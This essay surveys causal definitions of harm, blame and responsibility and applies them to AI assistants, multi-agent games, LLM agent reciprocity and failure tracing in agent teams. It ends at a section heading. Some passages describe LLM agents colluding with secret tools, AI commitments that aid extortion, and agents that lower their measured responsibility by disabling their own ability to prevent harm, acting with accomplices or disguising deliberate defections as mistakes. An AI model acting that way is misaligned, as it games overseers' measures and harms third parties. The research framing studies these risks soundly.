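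Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. Suppose Alice has invested $80 and expects $100 back, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the guaranteed $10, however strong the penalty. It scales the investment up or down, or cancels it, because the penalty counts market fluctuations as if the assistant had caused them. An assistant that is sufficiently averse to harm takes the $10.

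Richens and colleagues tested the measure on a published model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the default. The most effective dose was 19.3 milligrams a day. With $\lambda = 100$, the best dose fell to 17.3 milligrams. A dose with 2% less effect on symptoms reduced the expected harm by 90%. They also proved, under mild conditions, that for any objective based only on actions and outcomes, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make the agent's best policy more harmful than an alternative that is at least as good for the user.

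Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, apply a similar definition to software that makes an expert choose her answer from a short list it provides. The software does harm when she gets the answer wrong with it but would have been right without it. The paper assumes that shortening the list never makes her do worse as long as the right answer stays on it. This is plausible, but no experiment can confirm it. Under this assumption, harm occurs exactly when the list leaves out the right answer and she would have found it herself. Designers can then estimate the harm from experts' unaided answers, before anyone uses the software, and keep it below a chosen limit. In tests with data from two studies of human predictions, reducing harm also reduced accuracy somewhat.

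### Objections from both sides

Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can never count as harmful. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the harm is 0. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, not the action the agent ought to take. To find out whether the drug hurt the patient, one should compare it with no drug. This answers the objection, but it means the investigator must choose a suitable default for each question, as with a default utility.

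A second objection is that comparing two actions fails in cases of preemption. Richens and colleagues can handle these cases by measuring harm only along selected causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that nothing determines which paths to select. The reply is that selecting the paths is part of specifying the question, as it is when medical researchers distinguish a treatment's direct effect from its total effect.

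Two stories support this reply. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to rescue him, shoots him so that he dies without pain. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first story but not in the second, although the two causal models are identical. Richens and colleagues count only the direct path in the theft but all paths in the shooting. Beckers and colleagues' definition does not distinguish the two cases if the default is that nobody attacks Bob, because both acts are then harms and neither is a strict harm.

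Richens and colleagues also argue that the rival definition implies harm where there is none. A soldier is drowning, and his officer does not try to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will fire only if the officer tries, and another only if he does not. The second one fires and the soldier dies. The soldier would have died either way, but H2 allows us to suppose a rescue while holding fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire. Under this definition, the officer harmed the soldier, and H3 holds too, so the harm was strict. The Halpern-Pearl definition gives the wrong result about the bodyguard's antidote for the same reason, because it does not account for how another agent would respond.

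With a default utility, a harm can also go uncounted. Suppose Alice steals from Bob, and Eve, out of pity, gives him the same amount. If Bob's default is the money he started with, H1 fails and the theft does not count as harm. To avoid this, the default would have to rise with the amount Alice steals. If we instead use a default action of not stealing and hold Eve's gift fixed, the harm equals the amount stolen.

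### How much harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend their definition to amounts. The harm done by an act with outcome $o$ is

$$\max_{x',\,o'} \; \max\big(0,\; \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)\big),$$

where the maximum covers every alternative $x'$ and outcome $o'$ for which the act, rather than $x'$, caused $o$ rather than $o'$. If there are none, the harm is 0. Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, the default tip is $20, and the waiter's utility is one hundredth of the tip in dollars. A customer who has only $5 and leaves it all does no harm. If she leaves $1, the harm is $0.05 - 0.01 = 0.04$. If she has $30, any tip of at least $20 does no harm, although $30 would be best for the waiter.

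This formula ignores H3, which the paper sets aside because it rarely matters, but H3 does matter in the example of Bob's car. If the car can only steer into the fence or do nothing, the harm from steering into the fence is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. If the car had done nothing, the best outcome it could have caused instead would have been hitting the fence, so the harm would have been $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$. The formula gives both options the same harm, although doing nothing leaves Bob much worse off. Setting the harm to 0 whenever H3 fails, which the paper mentions as a possibility, gives 0 for the fence and 0.5 for doing nothing.

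The two groups also disagree about the treatments. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative and take being cured as the default. Treatment 1 then harms the patients it fails to save whom Treatment 2 would have cured, which is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 16\%$ of all patients. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% it kills. Richens and colleagues object that when a drug helps less than another would have, people normally call it less effective, not harmful.

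Beckers and colleagues answer that if the default is not to treat, treating nobody harms nobody. Someone who wanted to minimise harm would then prefer no treatment to Treatment 2, although 50% of patients would die instead of 20%. Richens and colleagues do not recommend minimising harm alone, but their formula also favours no treatment when $\lambda$ is above 3, because Treatment 2 is worth $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$ and no treatment is worth 0.5. They used $\lambda$ values of 10 and 100 in the drug experiment.

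### Why adding up harm can mislead

Beckers and colleagues give several reasons for caution about the obvious way to judge a policy, which is to multiply the harm in each context by the context's probability, then add the results for everyone affected.

In one example, a driverless car that travels at the speed limit has a one in a million chance of a fatal accident, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. A quick, safe trip is worth 1 to the passenger, a slower one 0.9, and death −1,000,000. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the higher speed and 0.1 at the lower. But people still prefer the faster car after hearing the figures. Beckers and colleagues therefore apply a weighting function $w$ to the probabilities:

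$$\sum_{u} w(\Pr(u)) \times \text{harm in context } u.$$

If people treat very small chances as zero, the higher speed counts as causing no harm. In other cases they give small chances too much weight, as when many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 2001.

The same idea addresses a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. People seem to think that one early death is a greater harm than five million headaches, that the headaches are a greater harm than five million people each running a one in a million risk of death, and that those risks are a greater harm than the one death. But the risk comes from driving to buy headache pills in the second comparison and from poisonous gas in the third. People ignore the familiar risk and exaggerate the frightening one, so they are judging two different situations. This explains their judgments but doesn't justify them,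 because either risk would kill five people on average. A regulator would be wrong to ignore road deaths just because drivers do.

A total also leaves out who is harmed. If a policy does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, most people would object more if all 1,000 belonged to one poor minority than if they were a random sample. Beckers and colleagues suggest listing the groups that need protection and adding a penalty to the total if the average harm to any listed group exceeds the population average by more than a set amount.

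Their treatment of forced organ donation is less convincing. A hospital could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by for his organs. They argue that if everyone's default is their current state of health, killing him harms him and sparing him harms nobody. But the five will die without the organs, which is worse than their current state. Under the definition, sparing the passer-by therefore harms all five unless their default is as low as death.

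Counting how many people an action harms creates another problem. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the harm rate, which is the share of people who do worse, from the harm value, which measures how much they can expect to lose. Either can be large even when an action is better on average. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that comparing treatments by the rate can lead in a circle. Their invented example concerns tuberculosis:

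| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die; 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis; 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis; 1/6 recover without side effects |

From worst to best, the outcomes are death, extensive resistance, lesser resistance, latent disease, recovery with side effects, and recovery without them. Trials cannot show how the same patient would have done on two treatments, so they give only a range for the harm rate. Strong antibiotics leave between a third and a half of patients worse off than they would be with no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave between a third and a half worse off than strong ones would. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak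 ones, even though weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would.

Sawant and Stensrud conclude that doctors should compare expected utilities, which cannot produce a circle. They concede that the ranking then depends on the utilities assigned to the outcomes, and that suitable utilities can put the three treatments in any order. Their example is not a problem for Richens and colleagues' formula as long as the default action stays the same, because each treatment then has a single value of $V$ and the treatments can't form a circle. The circle appears because the comparison in each trial uses a different baseline.

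### Whether outcompeting a rival is harm

In a game, one player's gain often depends on another's loss, so the choice of default matters even more. In *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games*, Hargreaves Heap and Ismail (2021) define harm to a player as a payoff below the one that player gets in a reference outcome, which can be any outcome of the game. Players start at the reference outcome and take turns to change their own action, pass or stay. No player may stay at an outcome where another player gets less than in the reference outcome. An outcome becomes final when two players choose to stay at it. If one player stays and the next moves on, the outcome where the first player stayed becomes the new reference.

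In one prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. Starting from mutual defection, one player can switch to cooperation. The other would get 4 by stopping there, but that would harm the first player, whose payoff would fall from 2 to 1. The second player's best remaining option is to cooperate as well. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail prove that farsighted players who follow the rule always reach an outcome where no player could get more without another getting less.

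They also prove that if the reference outcome already has this property, play ends there. This result is less attractive when one player exploits the other in the reference outcome. Mutual cooperation would reduce the exploiter's payoff from 4 to 3, so the rule preserves the exploitation.

Neither of the two causal definitions has been worked out for competitors, but Beckers and colleagues' formula extends to them easily. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that two bakers, Dora and Emil, set their prices at the same time. Dora can also sell below cost. Her payoff comes first:

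| | Emil charges a high price | Emil charges a low price |
|---|---|---|
| Dora charges a high price | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| Dora charges a low price | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |
| Dora sells below cost | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |

In the only equilibrium, both charge a low price and get 6. Emil can guarantee himself 2 by charging a low price. If he does so, he would have got 12 had Dora charged a high price, so H2 holds for both of her other options. The harm she does him then depends on his default:

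| Emil's default | Harm if Dora charges a low price | Harm if Dora sells below cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10, because he is entitled to the profit from high prices | 4 | 8 |
| 6, his equilibrium payoff | 0 | 4 |
| 2, the payoff he can guarantee himself | 0 | 0 |

The equilibrium payoff seems the best default here, because it separates ordinary competition from an attack that costs Dora money too. It is less useful in games with several equilibria, or where the only equilibrium is bad for everyone. An entitlement has to come from outside the game, such as from a contract or a law, and few people would think Emil has a right to high prices. The guaranteed payoff is an odd default because only players who take a chance can suffer harm. By definition, nobody can push a player who plays safe below it. If Emil had charged a high price and Dora had sold below cost, he would have got 0, and the harm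 would have been 2.

The way a rival is harmed may matter as well as the amount of harm. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) distinguishes contestants who promote their own work from those who sabotage a rival's. Both tactics lower the rival's chance of winning, but sabotage reduces the rival's output and helps every other contestant. Richens and colleagues' path-specific measure could express this difference by counting only the harm that passes through the rival's output.

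Experiments with AI agents also need a default, and can use a run without the suspect behaviour. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) compares games with and without collusion between two language models, using the games without it as the baseline. In Cleanup, where agents collect apples and maintain a river, most of the harm came from holding the victims' scores down. In another game, Liar's Bar, it came mainly from the colluders' own gains. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, a colluder's gain is not itself a harm, because victims are harmed only if they end up below their default. The victims' baseline score is a reasonable choice of default.

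Some researchers prefer to assess harm without using the agents' utilities. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses a standard definition of collusion, in which agents act to benefit jointly at a victim's expense, but objects that AI agents may not have coherent utilities. It relies instead on the actual harm to third parties as judged by outsiders, who then have to choose the default.

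### Harm on the lake

No fisherman harmed another by overfishing. No single fisherman's catch caused the deaths under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, so H2 fails for each of them. Richens and colleagues' formula, with holding back as the default action, also gives a harm of 0.

Any 91 of the 100 men together harmed the other nine. With the payoffs used earlier, each of the nine got 2 and would have got 12 if the 91 had held back. If the default is 11, which is the payoff when everyone holds back, then H1 and H2 hold and the harm to each is $11 - 2 = 9$. H3 holds too, so the harm was strict. Each of the 91 took part in the harm without doing any by himself. One of the nine could claim compensation from the group, but he would need a separate rule, such as the Shapley value, to work out what each neighbour owed him.

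Whether even the group did harm depends on the default. A fisherman can guarantee himself only 2, by overfishing, and he also gets 2 in the equilibrium where everybody overfishes. If either payoff is the default, H1 fails and nobody harmed anybody. If the default comes from an equilibrium in which nine men overfish, it is 11 or 12, and the group did harm. To call the empty lake a harm, one must hold that the fishermen were entitled to more than their own best responses gave them.

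Philosophers have debated whether acts can do harm together when none does harm alone. Derek Parfit suggested that they can, and Neil Feit developed the idea into the rule that several events together harm a person if they are the smallest set such that the person would have been better off had none of them occurred. Petersson (2018), in *Over-determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, objects that this rule rests on a mistake about which counterfactual comparison is relevant, and that such sets of events make nobody worse off. The choice of comparison could matter in the lake example, because if the 91 had not *all* overfished, perhaps only one of them would have held back, and the fish would still have died. Beckers and colleagues' definition avoids the ambiguity because H2 requires a specific alternative, which here is that all 91 hold back. The investigator still has to defend that alternative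 as the right one.

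## Reciprocity, punishment and conflict between AI agents

Someone who thinks a rival has harmed him may retaliate, but whether retaliation is warranted often depends on whether the rival meant to cause harm. In a repeated game, a player who is too suspicious can start a feud over an accident, though rivals can exploit a player who is too trusting.

### A defection that may have been a mistake

Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 8. Of the potential partners, 10% always defect. The rest mean to cooperate but defect by mistake 5% of the time, and they stop cooperating for good once the other player defects. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, a mistaken defection, like a seizure, is not an intended action.

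Out of 1,000 partners, 100 defect on purpose in the first round and 45 of the other 900 do so by mistake. The probability that a defection in that round was intended is therefore

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.69.$$

Whether to retaliate also depends on how much the relationship is worth. Defecting in the next round saves the player 2 units of payoff. But there is a 31% chance that the partner is honest, in which case retaliation would end a relationship worth some amount $V$. Forgiving once is better if $0.31V > 2$, or $V$ is more than about 6.4. Mutual cooperation is worth about 6 a round, so two more rounds would be enough. If cooperating gave the partner only 3, mutual cooperation would be worth about 1 a round, and the relationship would have to last at least seven more rounds.

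If the partner defects again in the second round, the probability of intent rises to 0.98, and $V$ would have to exceed about 90. The answer also depends on how many partners always defect. If only 2% did, the probability of intent after one defection would be 0.29.

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, studied how people handle this uncertainty. Their 338 subjects played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. In most versions, a computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. Some players saw both what their partner had chosen and what had actually happened, and others saw only what had happened. The cooperation rates in the last four games were:

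| Benefit of cooperation divided by its cost | Choices hidden | Choices shown | No mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

When a partner's choice differed from the result, players matched the choice in their next move 82% of the time. A minority also considered the result. When the benefit was low, some players punished accidental defections, and when it was high, some forgave a partner who had tried to defect but cooperated by accident.

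Outside a laboratory, people usually have to rely on what others say they intended. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let players state their intended moves in a similar game. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the benefit of cooperating was high but reduced it when the benefit was low.

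### Kindness and anger

In these calculations players care only about their own payoffs, and intentions matter because they help predict what a partner will do. Some economists instead let a player's payoff depend directly on beliefs about the other player's intentions. In Matthew Rabin's 1993 model, a player is kind if he believes he is giving the other more than a fair benchmark, roughly the midpoint of what he could have given. Players gain from being kind to those they think are kind to them, and unkind to those they think are unkind. If the stakes are small enough, mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, although mutual defection remains one too.

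Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games*, model anger. A player is frustrated if the best he can now expect is less than he expected at the start. When choosing an action, a frustrated player $i$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi_i] - \theta_i \sum_{j \neq i} B_{ij}\, \mathbb{E}[\pi_j],$$

where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are the players' material payoffs, $\theta_i$ is how prone player $i$ is to anger, and $B_{ij}$ is how much of his frustration he blames on player $j$. The blame he puts on any one player cannot exceed his frustration.

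In the main example, Ann can make Bob a fair offer, which gives each of them 2, or a greedy one. If Bob accepts the greedy offer, Ann gets 3 and he gets 1. If he rejects it, both get 0. If Bob was certain Ann would make a fair offer but she makes a greedy one, his frustration is $2 - 1 = 1$. Rejecting the offer costs him 1 and costs Ann 3, so if he blames her for all of his frustration, he rejects it when $\theta$ is above 1/3.

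How much he blames her depends on the kind of anger:

- **Simple anger** is directed at everyone in the game, including bystanders.
- **Anger at behaviour** compares what Bob can expect now with what he could have expected if Ann had acted differently. Here the difference is 1, so he blames her for all of his frustration.
- **Anger at intentions** compares what Ann expected Bob to get with the most she could have planned to give him. If Bob thinks she planned to be greedy with probability $p$ and expected him to accept with probability $q$, he blames her by $p(2-q)$, up to a maximum of 1.

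If Bob is sure that Ann planned to be greedy with a probability of only 0.1 and expected him to accept, his blame is 0.1. He then rejects the offer only if $\theta$ is above 3.3.

The causal notion of intention instead asks whether an outcome was part of Ann's reason for acting. If the model treats the two payoffs as separate variables, Ann would still prefer the greedy offer even if Bob were guaranteed to get 1 either way, so his loss is only a side effect. If the model instead defines her share as whatever remains of 4 after Bob's, she intends his low share as a means. Battigalli and colleagues' formula assigns the same blame in both cases, because it measures only how much less Ann expected Bob to get than she could have arranged. This makes it closer to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness, though theirs also reduces blame according to how much worse the alternative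 would have been for her.

Anger at intentions is also a poor deterrent in this model. Suppose Ann plans a fair offer because she expects Bob to reject a greedy one. In equilibrium, Bob knows her plan and never changes his mind about it. If she makes a greedy offer, he treats it as a slip and accepts it without blaming her. Ann can foresee this, so she has no reason to be fair. Anger at behaviour does deter her if $\theta$ is at least 1/3. Anger at intentions fails largely because the model assumes that Bob never revises his beliefs about Ann's plans, an assumption Battigalli and colleagues find questionable. In the prisoner's dilemma above, by contrast, one defection raised the estimated probability that the partner was hostile from 0.10 to 0.69.

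Experiments suggest that blame matters but doesn't always follow intentions. In one, people were frustrated by bad luck but did not take it out on a bystander. In another, people had an agent invest for them, and many punished the agent for taking a risk only when it turned out badly. This fits anger at behaviour better than anger at intentions.

Anger at behaviour, like the but-for test, has difficulty with cases where no single person could have prevented the harm. Battigalli and colleagues imagine a man who leaves a building and is soaked when several people throw buckets of water at him at once. He cannot blame any of them, because the others would have soaked him anyway. On the lake, each fisherman expected a payoff of 2 and got 2, so he is not even frustrated. A fisherman who had expected his neighbours to hold back would be frustrated, but he could not blame any one of the other ninety-nine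 for the loss of the fish.

### Agents that count their own responsibility

An agent could also avoid conflict by considering, before it acts, how much responsibility it would bear. *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2025) includes this responsibility in an agent's utility. The agents move simultaneously in each state, and chance helps to determine the next state. An agent may randomise, but its strategy depends only on the current state, so it can retaliate for an earlier action only if the state includes a record of it.

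The paper combines two kinds of responsibility. An agent is actively responsible for an avoidable outcome if its own actions ensured that outcome whatever the others did. It is passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome, given how the others acted. Each agent weighs its degrees of both against its reward, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium. But the paper works out equilibria only for rewards alone or responsibility alone, so it does not show how agents would trade one for the other.

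*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, by Mu and Najib, replaces these degrees with a Shapley share $D_i$ of the increase in the probability of a bad outcome. Agent $i$'s utility is its expected reward minus $\lambda D_i$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on responsibility. For the two cars at the snowy junction, the degrees of responsibility for a crash, with the first car's first, are:

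| | Second car brakes | Second car does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| First car brakes | 0, 0 | 0, 0.08 |
| First car does not brake | 0.48, 0 | 0.64, 0.24 |

The paper's equilibrium for this example leaves out the crash that happens when neither car brakes. A simpler version gives each car a reward of 1 for the time it saves by not braking, and ignores the damage from a crash. With no weight on responsibility, neither car brakes and they are certain to crash. With $\lambda = 3$, the first car's responsibility penalty for not braking is at least $3 \times 0.48 = 1.44$, so it brakes. The second car's penalty is then only $3 \times 0.08 = 0.24$, so it does not brake. The chance of a crash falls from 1 to 0.2. The second car would brake as well only if $\lambda$ were above 12.5.

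The same rule protects the fish only if the weight $\lambda$ is very large. When $k$ fishermen overfish and the fish die, each of them bears $1/k$ of the responsibility, so responsibility deters each one less as $k$ grows. If all hundred overfish and $\lambda = 50$, each loses 0.5 through his share of responsibility but gains 1 from the larger catch, so nobody stops. Only a weight above 100 would rule out this equilibrium.

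Both papers also provide a logical language for checking such systems automatically. For example, a designer can check whether two cars have strategies that keep the chance of a crash within two steps below some limit, or whether one car's responsibility stays below a limit under given strategies. This checking is provably in PSPACE, so the memory required grows at most polynomially with the size of the model, although the time may grow exponentially. The 2026 paper proves that computing an equilibrium is also in PSPACE, but only for goals of reaching or avoiding certain states. Gladyshev and colleagues report an efficient checking procedure for their logic of responsibility for risks, which does not involve computing equilibria.

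These results concern the definitions. Mu and colleagues suggest that a designer could treat the weights as norms, so that agents face sanctions or receive rewards according to their responsibility. The 2026 paper proposes adding responsibility to the rewards of agents that learn together. Neither paper tests whether agents trained this way would behave better.

### Threats and coercion

In games where a leader moves and a follower responds, Battigalli and colleagues define a threat as the follower's plan to punish the leader for the move the leader would make if both cared only about material payoffs. If the leader gives in, the follower does better than in the ordinary equilibrium. For example, Bob might threaten to reject a greedy offer from Ann. Since rejecting it costs Bob money, the threat is not credible if Ann knows he cares only about money.

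They prove that a follower who is sufficiently prone to anger at the other player's behaviour can make a threat to retaliate credible and profit from it. In the two-player games they study, being prone to this anger never lowers the follower's material payoff, as long as no two outcomes are tied. A developer could therefore gain an advantage by building an agent that visibly retaliates even when doing so lowers its own payoff.

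AI agents may not need anything like anger to make credible threats, because they may be able to commit in advance to carrying them out. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes commitment as a natural solution to problems of trust, but warns that it also helps extortionists. Suppose a hacker locks a company out of data it values at 100 and demands 30. The company gains by paying only if it thinks the chance of getting the data back is above 0.3. A hacker who can commit to restoring the data after payment removes this doubt, which makes the crime more profitable.

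The report also warns that credible threats tied to complicated demands could make coercion with AI-controlled weapons more common, that an agent could use a commitment to shift risks onto others, and that an agent that commits to cooperating unconditionally could be exploited. It adds that several agents might race to commit first. If two agents have 100 to divide and each has already committed to refusing anything below 60, neither gets anything. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda on cooperation and conflict likewise treats the credibility of threats and promises as a central problem. Both works identify risks and propose research, but neither measures how often AI agents would make or carry out threats.

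The causal definitions could help to describe coercion, but a test for intention alone would not identify it, because the hacker and Bob both intend to change what someone else does. The two cases differ in the default used to judge harm. Most people would say that the company is entitled to its data, but few would say that Ann is entitled to a payoff of 3.

### How language models respond to defection

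Some recent experiments suggest that explanations make language models more forgiving. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) had models play a repeated game in which moves sometimes went wrong. One type of agent retaliated harshly without messages, but when agents could exchange them, its probability of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 0.09 to 0.22. The paper attributes this to honest messages letting a partner recognise an occasional defection as a mistake. But the messages also carried information about the sender's next move, which could encourage cooperation whether or not the agent thought the earlier defection was a mistake.

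Apologies have had mixed results. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), models chose whether to apologise and how much compensation to offer. Both sides cooperated after some costly apologies, but after others only one side cooperated or both continued to defect.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports retaliation followed by forgiveness. In its game, each agent chooses a quantity, and larger quantities count as defection. The experimenters set the opponent's quantity to 5.625, and the agent responded with 5.0. They then lowered the opponent's quantity to 2.5 as an "apology", and the agent returned to 3.75. The retaliation was very mild. The paper's profit formula implies that the most profitable response was about 4.7, and choosing 5.0 instead reduced the agent's profit by less than 1%. The experimenters imposed both of the opponent's moves, so the test shows a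 response to behaviour, not to a partner's intention.

Other models have punished without apparent regard for blame. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) let agents pay to punish others in a game where everyone could contribute to a common fund. The models punished the most conspicuous contributor, even in the first round, before anyone had done anything to them. Being punished in one round also did not lead them to punish in the next. The option to punish raises contributions among people, but it reduced cooperation among the models, which the paper attributes to the cost of punishing.

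A model can also be too forgiving. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o often still cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma after the other player had moved first and defected. A partner could exploit such an agent without making any threat.

Researchers use "intention" in different senses. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses "behavioural intention" for the rule that links an agent's moves to the history of play, such as copying the partner's last move. Knowing this rule helps predict the agent's moves, but agents can follow the same rule for different reasons. Repeating Rand and colleagues' experiment with language models, and showing each agent both the move its partner chose and the actual result, would test more directly whether models respond to intentions.

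### Exploiting the rules and blaming the wrong agent

Penalising agents for responsibility may lead them to reduce their measured responsibility without behaving any better. Suppose the first car at the snowy junction neglects its tyres, so that its chance of failing to stop rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If neither car brakes, the first car's responsibility for the crash falls from 0.64 to 0.32. With $\lambda = 3$, its penalty for driving on is now at most $3 \times 0.32 = 0.96$, which is less than the time it saves, so it no longer brakes. The second car doesn't brake either, and the crash is certain again.

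The designer can close this loophole by making tyre maintenance one of the car's choices in the game. The car's responsibility then returns to 0.64, because it could have maintained its tyres and braked. But this works only if the designer has anticipated every way an agent could make itself less able to prevent harm.

Acting with an accomplice can also help an agent avoid or reduce blame. Someone who throws a bucket of water alone can be blamed under the rule for anger at behaviour, but if two people throw together, neither can be blamed. The Shapley value divides responsibility between them, so each still receives a smaller penalty than one person acting alone.

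An agent can also disguise deliberate defections as mistakes. Suppose honest partners defect by mistake in 5% of rounds, while a cheat defects in 10%, half the time on purpose. A player who tolerates up to nine defections in a hundred rounds will wrongly accuse about 3% of honest partners and miss about 45% of cheats. Lowering the limit would catch more cheats but punish more honest partners.

Punishing a partner who defected by mistake can start a conflict that neither player wanted. Suppose two honest players each have an independent 5% chance of defecting by mistake in any round, and each stops cooperating at the other's first defection. The chance that neither makes a mistake in ten rounds is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36, so nearly two thirds of such pairs will stop cooperating within ten rounds. A player who is unaware of their own mistake will see the other's response as an unprovoked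 attack.

In some models of reciprocity, hostility can arise even when no one has made a mistake. In a later model that builds on Rabin's idea, Ann may make a greedy offer although she expects Bob to reject it. She thinks he foresees the offer and plans to reject it, so she considers him unkind and punishes him in advance. His rejection then confirms what she expected. Battigalli and colleagues' model excludes this, because Ann moves first and nothing has yet frustrated her. But an AI agent that predicts hostility and acts on the prediction could cause the conflict it was trying to avoid, and a commitment to retaliate automatically would leave no chance to correct a mistake.

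## Tracing failures in systems of AI agents

Engineers can misjudge what caused a team of language-model agents to fail, just as an agent can misjudge what caused its loss and retaliate against the wrong partner. An error may become visible only after several other agents have passed it on. The definitions of cause and responsibility could guide the engineers' search, but they require a causal model, and engineers usually have only a log.

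### From a log to a causal model

Suppose three agents each solve the same arithmetic problem, and a fourth reports the majority answer. All three make the same mistake. Correcting one answer would still leave a wrong majority, so no single agent's mistake is a but-for cause of the wrong report. Each of the three has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because two answers would have to be corrected to change the report.

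To reach such a verdict about a real failure, an investigator needs a record of the agents' messages and actions, a graph of which ones influenced which, and a way to rerun the system with a step changed. A chronological log does not contain the graph, since an agent may ignore the latest message and act on a much earlier one. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) infers the links from handoffs between agents and from distinctive numbers or phrases that recur. *CAM* (Lyu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) takes them from the fixed order in which the agents work. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) requires every agent to cite the messages it is acting on, which gives the graph directly but relies on the agents to cite honestly.

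Changing a step and rerunning the rest is a post-policy intervention. The other agents keep their models and instructions but respond to the new message. To hold one agent's response fixed, as the Halpern-Pearl definition allows, the investigator inserts the recorded message instead of letting the agent answer again.

The fault may also lie outside the messages. *CARE* (2026) describes a method for customer-service agents that, where feasible, reruns a failed case while varying the model, its instructions and its tools independently. If the reruns cannot isolate the cause, the method labels it unknown to avoid retraining a model to compensate for a broken tool.

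### Why reruns can disagree

Language models usually pick each word at random from the likely ones. A team of agents that fails 40% of the time will succeed in 60% of reruns even if nothing changes, so one success after a correction is weak evidence that the corrected step mattered. A counterfactual keeps the context fixed, including every random choice, whereas an ordinary rerun makes new random choices. Many reruns can show how likely failure is after the correction, but not whether the original failure would still have happened.

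Lyu and colleagues reduce the problem by setting the models' temperature to zero, which makes them choose the most likely word each time. Small differences can remain because servers often process several requests together. Du and Chen explain that this changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. Du and Chen get exact reruns only when they fix the model weights, software and random seeds, and run one at a time on an otherwise idle server. An investigator who uses a model through a company's online service cannot normally arrange this.

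For such models, Audita compares failure rates over $n$ reruns with the change and $n$ without it. It reports a cause only if the observed rate falls by at least

$$\delta + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest drop that counts and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a false report. If $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $n$ is 100, the rate has to fall by about 0.30 more than $\delta$. Reducing that margin to 0.10 takes 877 reruns of each version for every suspected cause.

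### How Audita grades causes

Audita is designed for disputes in which companies blame one another's machines. Each message carries a digital signature, citations of other messages and a statement of the effect its author intended. The investigator declares an outcome, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person, and the software follows the citations back from it. Each message it finds becomes a variable that records whether the message is present or absent. If an agent had a duty to send a message and did not, the missing message also gets a variable, so an omission can be a cause.

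A message then faces a two-part test:

- **Production.** Its intended effect must have come about and contributed to the outcome. In the story of Suzy and Billy, this removes Billy's throw, because his rock never hit the bottle.
- **Dependence.** The message must belong to an actual cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.

If $X$ is a minimal set of messages to change and $W$ is the set held at recorded values, the grade is

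$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}.$$

An agent's grade is the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages. In all of Du and Chen's scenarios, nothing needs to be held fixed after the production test, so the grade is $1/|X|$. This agrees with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility and equals 1/2 for each of the three agents above.

Audita reports a cause only after a rerun confirms it. It also checks whether the agent broke a duty registered in advance. An agent that faithfully relays a harmful order can have a grade of 1 without being culpable.

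The verdict on culpability depends heavily on the registered duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the verdict changed in 69.8% of cases.

### What the experiments show

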